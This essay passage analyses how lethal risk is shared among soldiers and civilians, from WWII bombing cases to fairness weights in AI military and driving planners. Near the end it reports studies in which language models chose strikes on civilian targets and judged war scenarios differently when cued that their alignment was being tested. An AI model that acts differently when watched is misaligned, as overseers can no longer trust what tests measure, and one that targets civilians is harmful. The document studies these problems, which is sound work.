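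Bazargan-Forward also warns against justifying large risks by extrapolating from small ones. Suppose a rescuer may impose a 5% risk of death on one innocent person to save another from certain death. Multiplying by twenty suggests that the rescuer may also kill one person to save twenty. But this does not follow if we have a duty to be especially cautious about imposing large risks on others, as we may.

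### False reports about flying bombs

In June 1944 Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft packed with explosives. Alexander, an RAF officer, writes in *Air and Space Power Review* that the Germans launched 244 of them on the night of 15–16 June, and that 70 landed on London. The Germans needed to know where the bombs were falling. According to telescoper.blog's *Doodlebug Summer* (2014), they asked a spy known as Garbo, who was really working for the British.

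British intelligence tried to mislead the Germans about where their bombs were landing. *The Double-Cross*, published by Flying Bombs and Rockets, describes how double agents reported that bombs that hit central London had flown too far, and that those that fell short were direct hits. If the Germans believed this, they would shorten the range, and more bombs would land south of the centre. Forces War Records reports that the aim was to push the attack towards Croydon, and that the few members of the government who knew, including Herbert Morrison, were uneasy about it.

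The plan redirected a threat. The deaths in the south were a side effect, because the plan would have worked even better if the bombs had landed in empty fields. The people who had grounds to complain were those in south London and its suburbs whose risk the plan was meant to raise. They were bystanders to the protection of central London, and nobody could warn them without revealing the deception. The Germans were responsible for firing the bombs, but Hurka notes that philosophers disagree about whether an enemy's wrongdoing makes the resulting deaths count less against one's own decision.

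Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, analysed the 2,420 flying bombs that hit the London region. For bombs launched from France in the main attack, the average point of impact was in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the probable target. In 1944 the inner boroughs north of the Thames had about 10,400 people per square kilometre, compared with about 6,800 in the inner boroughs south of the river.

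If deaths rise in proportion to population density, moving bombs from north to south would cause about 66 deaths for every 100 it prevented. That is roughly three lives saved for every two lost, well below five to one. On Evans and Delaney's curve for 1944, density halved about every 6 km from the centre. Around Croydon, some 15 km from Tower Bridge, it would be about a fifth of the density at the centre. Moving bombs from the centre to Croydon might have come close to five to one, but the bombs scattered too widely for anyone to move them that precisely. Half of those that hit the London region landed more than about 12.5 km from Tower Bridge.

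Evans and Delaney conclude that the deception did not significantly change where the bombs fell, although popular accounts say it worked and saved many lives. German missile officers said they had never changed their aiming points, and an error of 5.6 km over a flight of about 200 km was normal for the V-1. If Evans and Delaney are right, the false reports probably killed few people in the south, or none. The residents could still complain that officials had tried to put them in greater danger.

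Pushing the bombs further south was also different from keeping them where they were. Since the bombs were already falling short, accurate reports might have helped the Germans to hit central London. Agents who lied only to prevent this were refusing to help the enemy improve its aim. South Londoners would have been safer if the agents had told the truth, but they could hardly demand that Britain help Germany kill people in the centre instead. They could object much more strongly to any attempt to draw the bombs towards them.

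### The French railways before D-Day

Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, Allied bombers attacked railways in France and Belgium to slow German reinforcements heading for the coast. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist turned scientific adviser on bombing, drew up the plan. *How Many Frenchmen Did You Kill?* (Dodd and Knapp, 2008) reports that it covered 79 rail centres, and that Churchill received a forecast of 80,000 to 160,000 civilian casualties, a quarter of them deaths. Zuckerman challenged this forecast, and *Bombing France* (Foucrier, 2020) gives his corrected estimate as 8,000 to 16,000 victims.

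Churchill proposed a ceiling of 10,000 deaths. Arthur Tedder, the deputy commander of the invasion, also agreed to attack only targets where he expected at most 100 deaths. If all 79 targets had reached that limit, the total would have been 7,900. Churchill remained opposed and appealed to Roosevelt, who refused on 11 May to restrict the commanders.

| Forecast, limit or count | Number |
|---|---|
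| First forecast of deaths | 20,000 to 40,000 |
| Churchill's ceiling | 10,000 deaths |
| German and Vichy count on 23 May | 6,062 deaths |
| German and Vichy count a week later | 10,776 deaths |
| Dodd and Knapp's estimate | Probably not much above 10,000 deaths |
| Foucrier's estimate | 12,000 to 15,000 deaths |

On 23 May Tedder told Churchill that he had a "credit balance" of 3,938 deaths. The phrase is chilling, but it at least shows that someone was counting the deaths. Some raids exceeded the limit set for each target. Foucrier reports that a raid on Noisy-le-Sec in April killed 464 civilians, and one on Marseille in May killed 1,752.

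The bombers created a new threat, and the deaths were a side effect, since wrecking an empty railway district would have delayed the Germans just as much. Whether the plan was fair to the French therefore depends largely on whether they stood to benefit from it or were bystanders. McMahan counts a serious loss of political liberty as a harm that a war can prevent, so most French people could expect to benefit from an invasion that would end the occupation. Their position was therefore quite different from that of civilians in a neutral country.

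But the danger fell mainly on people who lived near railways. In a district of 2,000 people, 100 expected deaths would mean a 5% risk for each resident. Someone there might reasonably doubt that liberation was worth that risk, especially if a family in the countryside would be liberated at almost no risk. McMahan's point about strategies helps less here than in the hostage example, because these people knew in advance that they lived beside a likely target.

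The French had not clearly consented either. Marie-Pierre Koenig, the Free French representative at Allied headquarters, said that the French "would take twice the losses to be rid of the Germans". The Free French in Algiers were more cautious in their documents, supporting accurate attacks on legitimate targets but condemning seemingly indiscriminate bombing from high altitude. René Massigli, who handled foreign affairs for the Free French, asked for a part in choosing the targets. The British chiefs of staff refused, and Churchill backed them, partly to keep Charles de Gaulle out of it. So the French had grounds to complain about how the Allies made the decision, even if it was the right one.

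Wide proportionality is harder to judge. If the plan had to save six innocent people for each one it killed, 10,000 deaths would require it to save 60,000. If a failed invasion would have led to 600,000 more innocent deaths than a successful one, the bombing would have met that standard by raising the chance of success by ten percentage points. Nobody knows how many more people would have died if the invasion had failed, or how much the bombing improved its chances. Dodd and Knapp report that the bombing had roughly halved railway capacity by late May. Foucrier thinks it mattered less than its supporters claimed, because four years of occupation had already worn out the network and Hitler kept many of his best troops near Calais until late July, expecting another landing. He accepts that the planners could hardly have known this beforehand, so his account is better evidence that some of the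 deaths were unnecessary than that the planners wronged the people who died.

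## Writing fairness into a planner's objective

Before D-Day, Churchill proposed a ceiling on French deaths, and Tedder agreed to a limit for each target. An AI planner needs rules like these in a form it can calculate. Its *objective* is the formula it uses to score plans. A *constraint* is a condition that a plan must meet to be considered. "Minimise casualties" is one possible objective, but it is ambiguous, because a staff officer who types it may mean only casualties on their own side.

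### What each rule selects

Here are five rules that a designer might choose, applied to the three plans.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | 60 | 40 | 30 | C |
| Fewest expected deaths among soldiers | 60 | 40 | 0 | C |
| Lowest maximum individual risk | 6% | 40% | 0.6% | C |
| Fewest expected deaths, with no added risk to civilians | 60 | 40 | Fails | B |
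| The same, with no individual risk above 10% | 60 | Fails | Fails | A |

The first three rules all select plan C. If the town had 15,000 inhabitants, plan C would have 90 expected deaths, and only the first rule would switch to plan B. The first two rules rank plan B second and the third ranks plan A second, so the choice of rule also matters if the commander rejects plan C.

The 10% cap adds 20 expected deaths because it replaces plan B with plan A. Any cap from 6% to just under 40% gives the same result. But a 5% cap, together with the bar on civilian risk, would rule out every plan, so the designer has to decide what the planner does in that case. The planner would select plan B if it dropped the cap and plan C if it dropped the bar. Neither fallback selects plan A, even though it exceeds the cap by only one percentage point.

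An absolute bar on civilian risk is also too strict for most real operations. Suppose a fourth plan had one expected death among the soldiers and gave each of the 5,000 townspeople a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The bar would rule out this plan in favour of plan B, which has 39 more expected deaths among the soldiers, to avoid a 0.5% chance that anyone in the town dies.

A designer must also say whether a cap applies to a soldier's risk in each operation or to their total risk across operations. A soldier who goes through plan A twice has a combined risk of 11.6% (1 − 0.94²), which a 10% cap on each operation would allow but a 10% cap on the total would not.

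### The weight of a civilian death

Instead of a bar, a designer could give civilian deaths extra weight. If one civilian death counts as much as w soldiers' deaths, then

score = expected soldier deaths + w × expected civilian deaths

The planner selects the plan with the lowest score. Plan A scores 60 and plan B scores 40 whatever w is, while plan C scores 30w. Plan C therefore beats plan B only if w is below 4/3, and beats plan A only if w is below 2.

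| Weight of a civilian death | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 4/3 | C, B, A |
| Between 4/3 and 2 | B, C, A |
| Above 2 | B, A, C |

These thresholds are the reciprocals of the exchange rates of three-quarters and one-half. Someone who thinks soldiers' duty to accept danger rules out any exchange rate above one-half is in effect setting w at 2.

No value of w selects plan A, because neither plan A nor plan B endangers civilians. Adjusting w can protect the town but not the ridge company. A planner meant to protect both needs a separate term or constraint for each.

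A weight also cannot correct a bad estimate. If the shells would kill 45 townspeople but the staff enters 30, a planner with w set at 1 will select plan C, although it would have selected plan B with accurate figures.

### Why counting deaths differently does not help

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a score based only on the number of deaths can favour equal risks only if it also favours gambling with lives. Changing how the planner scores the number of deaths might therefore protect the ridge company without a separate fairness term, but the planner would then favour such gambles too.

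Two people are enough to show why. Suppose their risks of death are p and q, and the deaths are independent. Their expected deaths are s = p + q, which stays fixed while the planner decides how to divide the risk. Then

- the chance that both die is pq
- the chance that neither dies is (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − s + pq
- the chance that exactly one dies is s − 2pq

If the two risks are s/2 + d and s/2 − d, then pq = s²/4 − d². This is largest when d is zero, so equal risks give the highest chance that both people die. They also give the highest chance that neither does. With two scouts and 0.4 expected deaths, the figures are:

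| Outcome | Risks of 40% and 0% | Risks of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither dies | 60% | 64% |
| Exactly one dies | 40% | 32% |
| Both die | 0% | 4% |

Now let u(k) be the planner's score for an outcome in which k people die, with higher scores better. Multiplying each score by its chance and collecting the terms gives

expected score = (1 − s)u(0) + s × u(1) + pq × [u(0) + u(2) − 2u(1)]

Only the last term depends on how the scouts share the risk. Equal risks make pq larger, so they improve the score only if u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1), which means the first death must lower the score by more than the second. If every death lowers it by the same amount, the bracket is zero and the planner scores both arrangements equally. This is why Keeney says that the expected number of deaths, a common measure of public risk, does not promote equity.

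People who want to avoid disasters usually think each further death in a single event is at least as bad as the one before, which is the opposite of Keeney's condition. A planner that followed the condition for larger numbers would choose a 1% chance of losing 1,000 soldiers over losing ten for certain. Few commanders would want such a planner, even if it treated the scouts fairly.

For the ten companies, the chance of more than 50 deaths rises fairly modestly, from about 2% under plan B to about 5% under the variant that gives all 1,000 soldiers a 4% risk. Most people would probably accept this increase to reduce the highest individual risk from 40% to 4%.

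Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the conflict also depends on the assumption that deaths are independent. If a single shell can hit at most one of the two scouts' posts, each scout can have a 20% risk with no chance that both die. If they ride in the same vehicle, there may be a 20% chance that both die. Soldiers in one company often share danger in the way the scouts in the vehicle do. If plan B meant a 40% chance of losing the whole company at once, spreading the danger over 1,000 soldiers whose fates were independent would make a disaster of that size much less likely.

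A staff often does not know how closely its soldiers' fates are linked. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* that the conflict then returns in another form. If one scout faces a 40% risk and the other none, the chance that both die is known to be zero, but if each faces a 20% risk, it could be anything from zero to 20%. They prove that making risks more equal always widens the range of possibilities. Any pattern of deaths that could occur under the unequal risks could also occur under the equal ones, because a hidden lottery might decide who faces which risk. A planner that optimizes for the worst case in that range will therefore tend to concentrate risk, unless its designers add a separate reason to spread it.

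Evidence about what the public wants is mixed. A reply to Keeney two years later, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain loss of one unidentified person out of N with an independent risk of 1/N for each person. In a large group, the second option carries about a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. Most people surveyed were more averse to disaster than attracted to equal risks. But when Rheinberger and Treich reviewed later studies in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, they found more evidence against an aversion to disaster than for it.

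It is better to measure fairness separately from the death toll. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process that assigns risks from the fairness of the deaths that follow. A technical note from the same year, *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, develops a measure of each and combines them with the number of deaths to rank options. Planners then don't have to pretend that the second death matters less than the first, but someone still has to choose how many additional deaths to accept for a fairer plan.

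### A planner for self-driving cars

Engineers in Munich built a working planner of this kind for road traffic. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe software that generates many possible paths for a car and estimates each road user's risk on every path. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected injury, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software first looks for paths that keep everybody below a maximum acceptable risk, and considers the others only if there are none. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and risk. The risk score has four parts:

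- *Total risk:* the average risk of all road users.
- *Equality:* the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair.
- *Worst-off:* the most serious injury that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- *Responsibility:* a discount on the risk of people who create the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules or driving a heavy vehicle.

The engineers ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, with equal weights for the principles. They left out the responsibility principle because the other simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard one that ignored risk. In the 100 riskiest situations for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put others at much less risk, especially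 pedestrians and cyclists. The benefit to pedestrians and cyclists was less clear in the collisions that occurred in the simulations, which the engineers blame partly on their risk model and the small number of accidents.

Applying the equality measure to the war plans gives a surprising result.

| People included | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 6,000 people | 1.67 points | 1.31 points | 0.17 points |
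| The 1,000 soldiers only | 0 | 7.2 points | 0 |

The figures are average differences in risk, in percentage points. If the measure includes the townspeople, plan A is the least equal of the three, because it puts 1,000 people in danger while 5,000 are safe. Plan B is then more equal than plan A and causes fewer deaths, so no weight on equality would make the planner choose plan A over plan B. If the measure includes only soldiers, plan A is perfectly equal, and the planner ranks it above plan B when the weight on equality is more than about 28% of the weight on average risk. A designer who wants to protect the ridge company therefore has to compare soldiers only with one another and protect the town by a different rule.

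The worst-off principle does not help in its original form because it ignores probability. Somebody could die under every plan, so all three tie.

The responsibility discount better reflects what soldiers owe civilians. If the planner reduces the weight of soldiers' risks by a share r because their role is to accept danger, a civilian death counts 1/(1 − r) times as much as a soldier's. Plans B and C tie at a discount of 25%, where a civilian death counts 4/3 times as much, and plans A and C tie at 50%, where it counts twice as much.

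Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, note a published objection that the design's principles can conflict. They add that the design estimates risk only from the car's point of view, so a driver who has the car in a blind spot may be in more danger than the software assumes.

Tolksdorf and his colleagues used 683 scenarios to test a planner that balanced the car's risk against everyone else's. It increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced other road users' risk by 8.4% to 22.3%, compared with a planner that considered only the car's risk. A third version, which considered only other people's risk, had the worst results overall because it put the car in so much danger. A military planner that counted only civilian deaths could go wrong in a similar way by accepting heavy losses among soldiers for a tiny gain in civilian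 safety.

Another approach is to rank people by priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a design in which software reduces the risk to the highest-ranked road users first, then to the next group. If a war planner ranked civilians highest, this approach would resemble the bar on civilian risk and have the same defect. It would treat even the smallest risk to a civilian as more important than any number of soldiers' lives.

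Geisslinger and his colleagues left the choice of weights to a future social consensus. Such a consensus will probably be harder to reach in war, since foreign civilians have no say in how an army configures its software.

### What military planners count

Armies have long used software to estimate losses. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, a tool for the US Army that turned a rough concept into a detailed plan in about 20 seconds, a job that usually took three or four officers two to eight hours. CADET estimated fuel use, ammunition use and "attrition", which covers losses of both soldiers and equipment. The commander then chose the plan that best achieved the aim and used resources most effectively. Soldiers' deaths affected that choice partly because they reduced fighting strength.

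The best-known recent system is Thunderforge, which the US Defense Innovation Unit awarded in March 2025 to a team that includes Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. It uses language models to draft operational plans and orders, and tests courses of action in automated wargames. In October 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* relayed a Breaking Defense report that the system was in use at the US Pacific and European Commands. The report also described an independent test in which planning teams finished their mission analysis 36% faster, and their work was at least as good as the control groups'. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* uses the same figure to advertise the company's e-book. These results measure speed and general quality, not how the system compares a soldier's death with a civilian's.

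MeriTalk reports that agents in the US military's Agent Network will support operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making under human supervision. The Department of War lists "the reduction of collateral risk" among its priorities, which suggests that it considers civilian harm. However, it gives no formula, weight or limit for that harm, and it does not mention how plans divide danger among soldiers. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of the project the Super Intelligence Office, though Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that existing programmes continue.

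The US Air Force also plans to use AI to explore courses of action for both sides in its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, as saying that some of an adversary's "guardrails may or may not be different". A wargame could therefore need one set of weights for the Air Force's side and another for the enemy, and the staff would at least have to write both down.

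Park and colleagues are no more specific about South Korea's proposed planner. They say its final step should select the plan most likely to succeed "while minimizing risks", but not whose risks. They also note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how advanced any country's system is. Some armed forces may have detailed fairness rules in their software, but none of these public descriptions includes any.

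### Casualty cut-off values

In approving air strikes, the US military has used a *casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from a higher level. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes two examples from Gregory McNeal, who pieced them together from leaked documents and testimony. The value was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and reportedly 35 for strikes in towns and cities in Afghanistan in 2008. Approval of strikes above the value could go as high as the Secretary of Defense or the president.

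A cut-off of 30 expected deaths determines who decides on a strike. It does not determine whether the strike is lawful, since the legal test is whether the harm is excessive for that particular target. A junior officer may have to refuse a strike with 29 expected deaths, even though a senior official may approve one with 31.

Copying such a number into a planner as a constraint would be a mistake. Suppose a planner minimises soldiers' deaths and must keep civilian deaths below 30. It would accept 29 civilian deaths to save one soldier, but reject 31 to save a thousand. In effect, w is zero below the limit and infinite above it.

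A limit on each strike can also fail to constrain a plan made up of many strikes. Plan C, with 30 expected deaths in the town, would have reached the Iraq value if it were a single strike. But it is a bombardment, and a staff could divide it into 60 fire missions with half an expected death each, all far below the limit. Tedder's limit of 100 deaths per target had a similar weakness, because the total depended on how many targets the bombers attacked. A limit for a whole plan would need to add up the expected deaths from all its strikes, and it still would not distinguish between deaths on one street and deaths spread across the town.

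### Language models without a written objective

A language model can recommend a plan without being given a formula. People then have to infer its priorities from its recommendations.

Drinkall tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries in a crisis over 14 turns, choosing from 30 possible actions. He ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three regions. He assigned an estimate of civilian deaths to each strike on a civilian or "dual-use" target, such as a power station that also supplies an army. He measured each model's tolerance for civilian casualties by averaging the estimates for the strikes it chose.

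| Model | Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | Average tolerated civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |

All three models attacked purely civilian targets, which the law of war forbids. The average number of deaths tolerated across the models rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, though nobody had told them to value civilians less as the crisis continued. If an army used such a model, the weight its planning gave to civilian lives would depend on the vendor and on how long the crisis had lasted.

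These results are now mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have replaced all three. The older models also had no military fine-tuning and played whole countries, whereas a staff's planner would work within a commander's orders.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested a range of models on 136 scenarios and found that all of them still had gaps in their compliance with the law of war. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Small models that can run on portable equipment often authorised strikes on hospitals or civilian areas, with no sign that they had classed these as protected. The more advanced models mostly avoided such gross errors but sometimes misjudged proportionality when balancing several tactical aims. Choosing between plans B and C requires this kind of judgment.

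Knowing the law is not enough to make that choice. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models on military doctrine with multiple-choice questions. In one question, about an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians, the correct answer restates the legal rules on excessive harm and feasible precautions. A model could choose that answer every time whether it weighted a civilian's death the same as a soldier's or ten times as heavily.

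*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (September 2026) raises a more awkward difficulty. It tested how much 20 models' judgments of a military action depended on its chance of success and the number of civilian victims. It then repeated the test with a cue that it was checking the models' alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. With the cue, 19 of the 20 models gave less weight to the chance of success. Twelve gave relatively more weight to the number of civilian victims, and eight gave relatively less. One of the eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored almost every scenario zero, so the number of victims could make little difference to its scores.

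So the weight an army measures in an obvious safety test may not be the one the model applies in a headquarters. Staff could check by asking the model to choose between plans B and C many times, varying the risk to the town. A model that counts all deaths equally should switch from plan C to plan B when each inhabitant's risk reaches 0.8%, at which point both plans have 40 expected deaths. A switch at 0.4% would imply a civilian weight of 2. If the switching point moved when the staff disguised the test as an ordinary planning request, they would know that the model had no stable weight. They could then set w themselves and use the model only to draft plans and estimate the risks.

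## When unfairness justifies rejecting an AI's plan

Even an AI planner with carefully chosen weights can recommend a plan that seems unfair to the people it endangers. Simpson thinks this is most likely when no human would have thought of the plan. His model is AlphaGo, the program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The move baffled expert commentators, and one said that humans never play it because it is bad, but it probably won AlphaGo the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI military planners to have it too.

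In his example, a planner sends a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in towns, especially to enemy infantry. The planner may have calculated that there is almost no enemy infantry nearby, and that a fast, heavily armed tank can drive the enemy from half-finished positions that block a vital bridge. But the commander may be unable to see those calculations, and the crew will know only that the order goes against their training.

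Simpson compares such a plan with the range of plans a human commander would probably choose. A plan outside that range puts some soldiers in more danger and usually makes others safer. Here the tank crew take on a risk that the infantry would otherwise have faced, and both groups may never find out. Nobody can check afterwards whether the plan reduced the danger overall, because the alternative never happened.

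A surprising plan is therefore a sign that danger has moved, but not that it has moved unfairly. An ordinary plan can also be unfair. Plan B, for example, puts one company on an exposed ridge, and any human staff might have thought of it.

### How much room Simpson leaves for refusal

Simpson holds that commanders may expose their soldiers only to the risk needed to achieve the campaign's objectives. If an army knows that a system's plans achieve those objectives better and with less risk, he thinks its commanders have a duty to follow them. He considers an objection from medicine, where patients may refuse a treatment recommended by an AI if nobody can explain the recommendation. Simpson replies that patients may risk their own health, but a commander would be risking the lives of soldiers who have to obey. He thinks commanders may not give up better results for "softer" values such as being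 able to explain a decision.

Like Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, this does not settle the choice between plans A and B, because each plan spares some soldiers a danger that the other imposes. Simpson also says commanders should minimise the risk to their personnel, which favours plan B if he means total risk and plan A if he means the highest risk to any one soldier. An objection to unfairness also differs from a demand for an explanation, because the ridge company is objecting to a danger to its own soldiers' lives.

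Simpson thinks an army may not use autonomous weapons to make its own soldiers safer by endangering people who are not liable to be killed, such as civilians. By the same principle, a commander could refuse plan C, which moves the danger from the soldiers to the town. Simpson sets no such limit on moving risk from one group of soldiers to another, so rejecting plan B requires a separate argument.

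### The argument for an override

The best case for rejecting plan B in favour of plan A has five premises:

1. The AI planner predicts deaths better than the commander does.
2. Better prediction does not settle how soldiers should share the risk.
3. The ridge company has a stronger complaint against plan B than anyone has against plan A.
4. That complaint outweighs 20 additional expected deaths.
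5. The commander has the standing to act on it.

The first premise is a concession. Someone who doubts the planner's figures may have a good reason to reject plan B, but the reason is that it may kill more people than the planner predicts, not that it is unfair.

### Trusting the forecast

A commander will have seen how the planner performs in exercises, but Simpson points out that a real enemy adapts in ways that an exercise cannot reproduce. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should treat the output of a more accurate AI as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgement. One way to do this is to average the two forecasts. Suppose the commander gives the planner's forecast twice as much weight as his own. The planner predicts 40 deaths on the ridge, and the commander is convinced that all 100 soldiers will die. The weighted average is 60, the same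 as under plan A. Even a commander this pessimistic would have no reason to reject plan B because of the expected deaths, unless he gave his own forecast more than a third of the weight.

He should still check how the planner reached its figure. *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (French and Lindsay, 2022) describes a flight-simulator experiment from the 1990s by Linda Skitka. People who had an automated aid noticed 59% of the problems that the aid failed to announce, while people without one noticed 97% of the same problems. Relying too heavily on a machine is called *automation bias*. The opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

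It can be hard to tell whether someone trusted a machine too much or too little. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. French and Lindsay blame automation bias. They say the ship's Aegis system identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew believed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, blame algorithm aversion. They say Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected its output. The two accounts contradict each other on what the system reported, so the case is weak support for a general policy of trusting or distrusting machines.

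### Whether an AI might judge fairness better

The second premise seems true, since two planners with identical forecasts can rank plans A and B differently if they have different objectives. But an AI might also be better than the commander at judging fairness.

Some evidence suggests that people find AI advice on ethics useful. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' ethical questions in the *New York Times*. The judges, who included business students, academics and clergy, did not know which advice came from whom. They rated the two about equally useful, and chose GPT-4's advice in 57% of direct comparisons. Much stronger models now exist. But an AI that gives newspaper readers useful advice may still judge poorly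 who should face a 40% risk of death.

Studies of how models divide goods are less encouraging. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered about their share of a pirates' treasure. The models' answers matched people's 55% to 67% of the time. More advanced models did no better, and GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, matched 61% of the time. The models applied stricter standards than people and were more likely to accept a share only if nobody else had a better one.

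This disagreement does not show that the models were wrong, since a stricter standard could be better. The more worrying result is that the wording of a question changed the standard. When the researchers examined the reasoning of three models, they found that the models used different criteria when asked whether a share was acceptable than when asked whether they wanted to swap it. A commander who asked whether the ridge company's risk was acceptable could get a different view of plan B than one who asked whether its soldiers would rather change places.

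Models may also be less strict about fairness when they divide goods among other people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models in this position put economic efficiency before fairness. An AI military planner is in the same position because it divides danger it will not face.

Human judgement can be unsteady too. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then considered an imaginary war in which six million people would die if every civilian was saved, and four million if every soldier was saved. They could also choose compromises. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 cadets changed their answer. When the adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The study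 had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the most recent advice a commander hears may strongly influence what he thinks is fair.

None of this undermines the second premise. If the staff told the planner to minimise deaths, its recommendation is not a judgement about fairness, even if the underlying model is good at judging fairness. The commander can ask the model separately whether saving 20 lives justifies raising the risk to 100 soldiers by 34 percentage points. If it gives good reasons to think so, the case for overriding the recommendation is weaker.

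### The ridge company's complaint

The third premise holds if complaints depend on risk, because a soldier on the ridge has 34 points at stake and a soldier in any other company has 6. It fails on the ex post view, which counts a death on the ridge the same as a death anywhere else on the line.

The ridge company might have a different kind of complaint. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, describes the philosopher Rahul Kumar's distinction between two reasons for rejecting a principle: it would leave a person worse off, or it would permit a type of conduct that the person has reason to object to, whatever its consequences. If an army sends a company to the ridge because it values those soldiers less, they have the second kind of complaint, which does not depend on whether we measure harm by risks or by outcomes.

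But this complaint is about how the army chose the company, and the commander can answer it by choosing again. If a fair draw sends another company that is equally able to hold the ridge, plan B still has 40 expected deaths. An unfair choice of company is therefore an excellent reason to reject the planner's assignment, but it does little to justify the 20 additional expected deaths under plan A.

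### How many lives fairness is worth

The fourth premise needs a limit, because the ridge company's complaint cannot outweigh an unlimited number of deaths. The cases below show this by keeping each soldier's risks the same and changing the number of soldiers on the rest of the line. In every case, plan A prevents 34 expected deaths on the ridge and gives every soldier elsewhere a 6% risk.

| Additional expected deaths under plan A | Soldiers elsewhere on the line | Expected deaths among them | Weight a ridge death needs |
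|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 583 | 35 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 900 | 54 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2,233 | 134 | 3.9 |
| 500 | 8,900 | 534 | 15.7 |

The last column shows how much more a death on the ridge must count than a death elsewhere for the two plans to tie. A strict comparison of individual risks favours plan A in every row, because the comparison is always 34 points against 6. That result is very hard to accept in the last row, where plan A would have 440 more expected deaths even if plan B were certain to kill all 100 soldiers on the ridge.

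With a gap of one death, an override seems reasonable, because the planner's forecast is unlikely to be accurate to within a single death and plan A would greatly reduce the danger to 100 people. With a gap of 20, spreading the danger more evenly doesn't seem to justify the extra deaths. To justify an override, the commander would have to believe that a death on the ridge counts about 1.6 times as much as a death elsewhere. People at very high risk may have a stronger claim to protection, but it is hard to say why the figure should be 1.6 and not 1.2, and at 1.2 the commander should keep plan B.

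Any limit also makes the ridge company's protection depend on how many other soldiers there are. If the commander will accept ten extra deaths but no more, he should choose plan A when there are 700 soldiers elsewhere and plan B when there are 800. The ridge soldiers might feel that their claim should not disappear because more troops have arrived. But those troops would be in danger under plan A, and ignoring them would mean treating their lives as if they did not matter.

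### The soldiers an override would kill

In the original case, plan A has 54 expected deaths in the other nine companies. All of those soldiers would be safe under plan B.

Suppose a soldier in company 3 dies after the commander rejects plan B. His family can say that he would certainly have lived if the commander had followed the recommendation. The family of a soldier who dies on the ridge under plan B can say only that he would probably have lived under plan A, where he still had a 6% chance of dying. If we compare what each soldier lost and how the commander could have prevented his death, the family from company 3 has at least as strong a complaint.

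The complaints have to depend on which plans are available, not on which one the army thought of first. The commander might argue that company 3 was never entitled to complete safety, because a human staff would normally have chosen plan A. But usual practice does not entitle the ridge company to a 6% risk either. If the army had always used plan B, overriding it would look like ordering 900 safe soldiers into danger.

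The commander can easily overlook these 54 soldiers. He can visit the ridge company before the battle and knows its soldiers' names, but he cannot know which soldiers will die elsewhere. One remedy is to have an officer argue for the other nine companies and show the commander their expected deaths before he decides.

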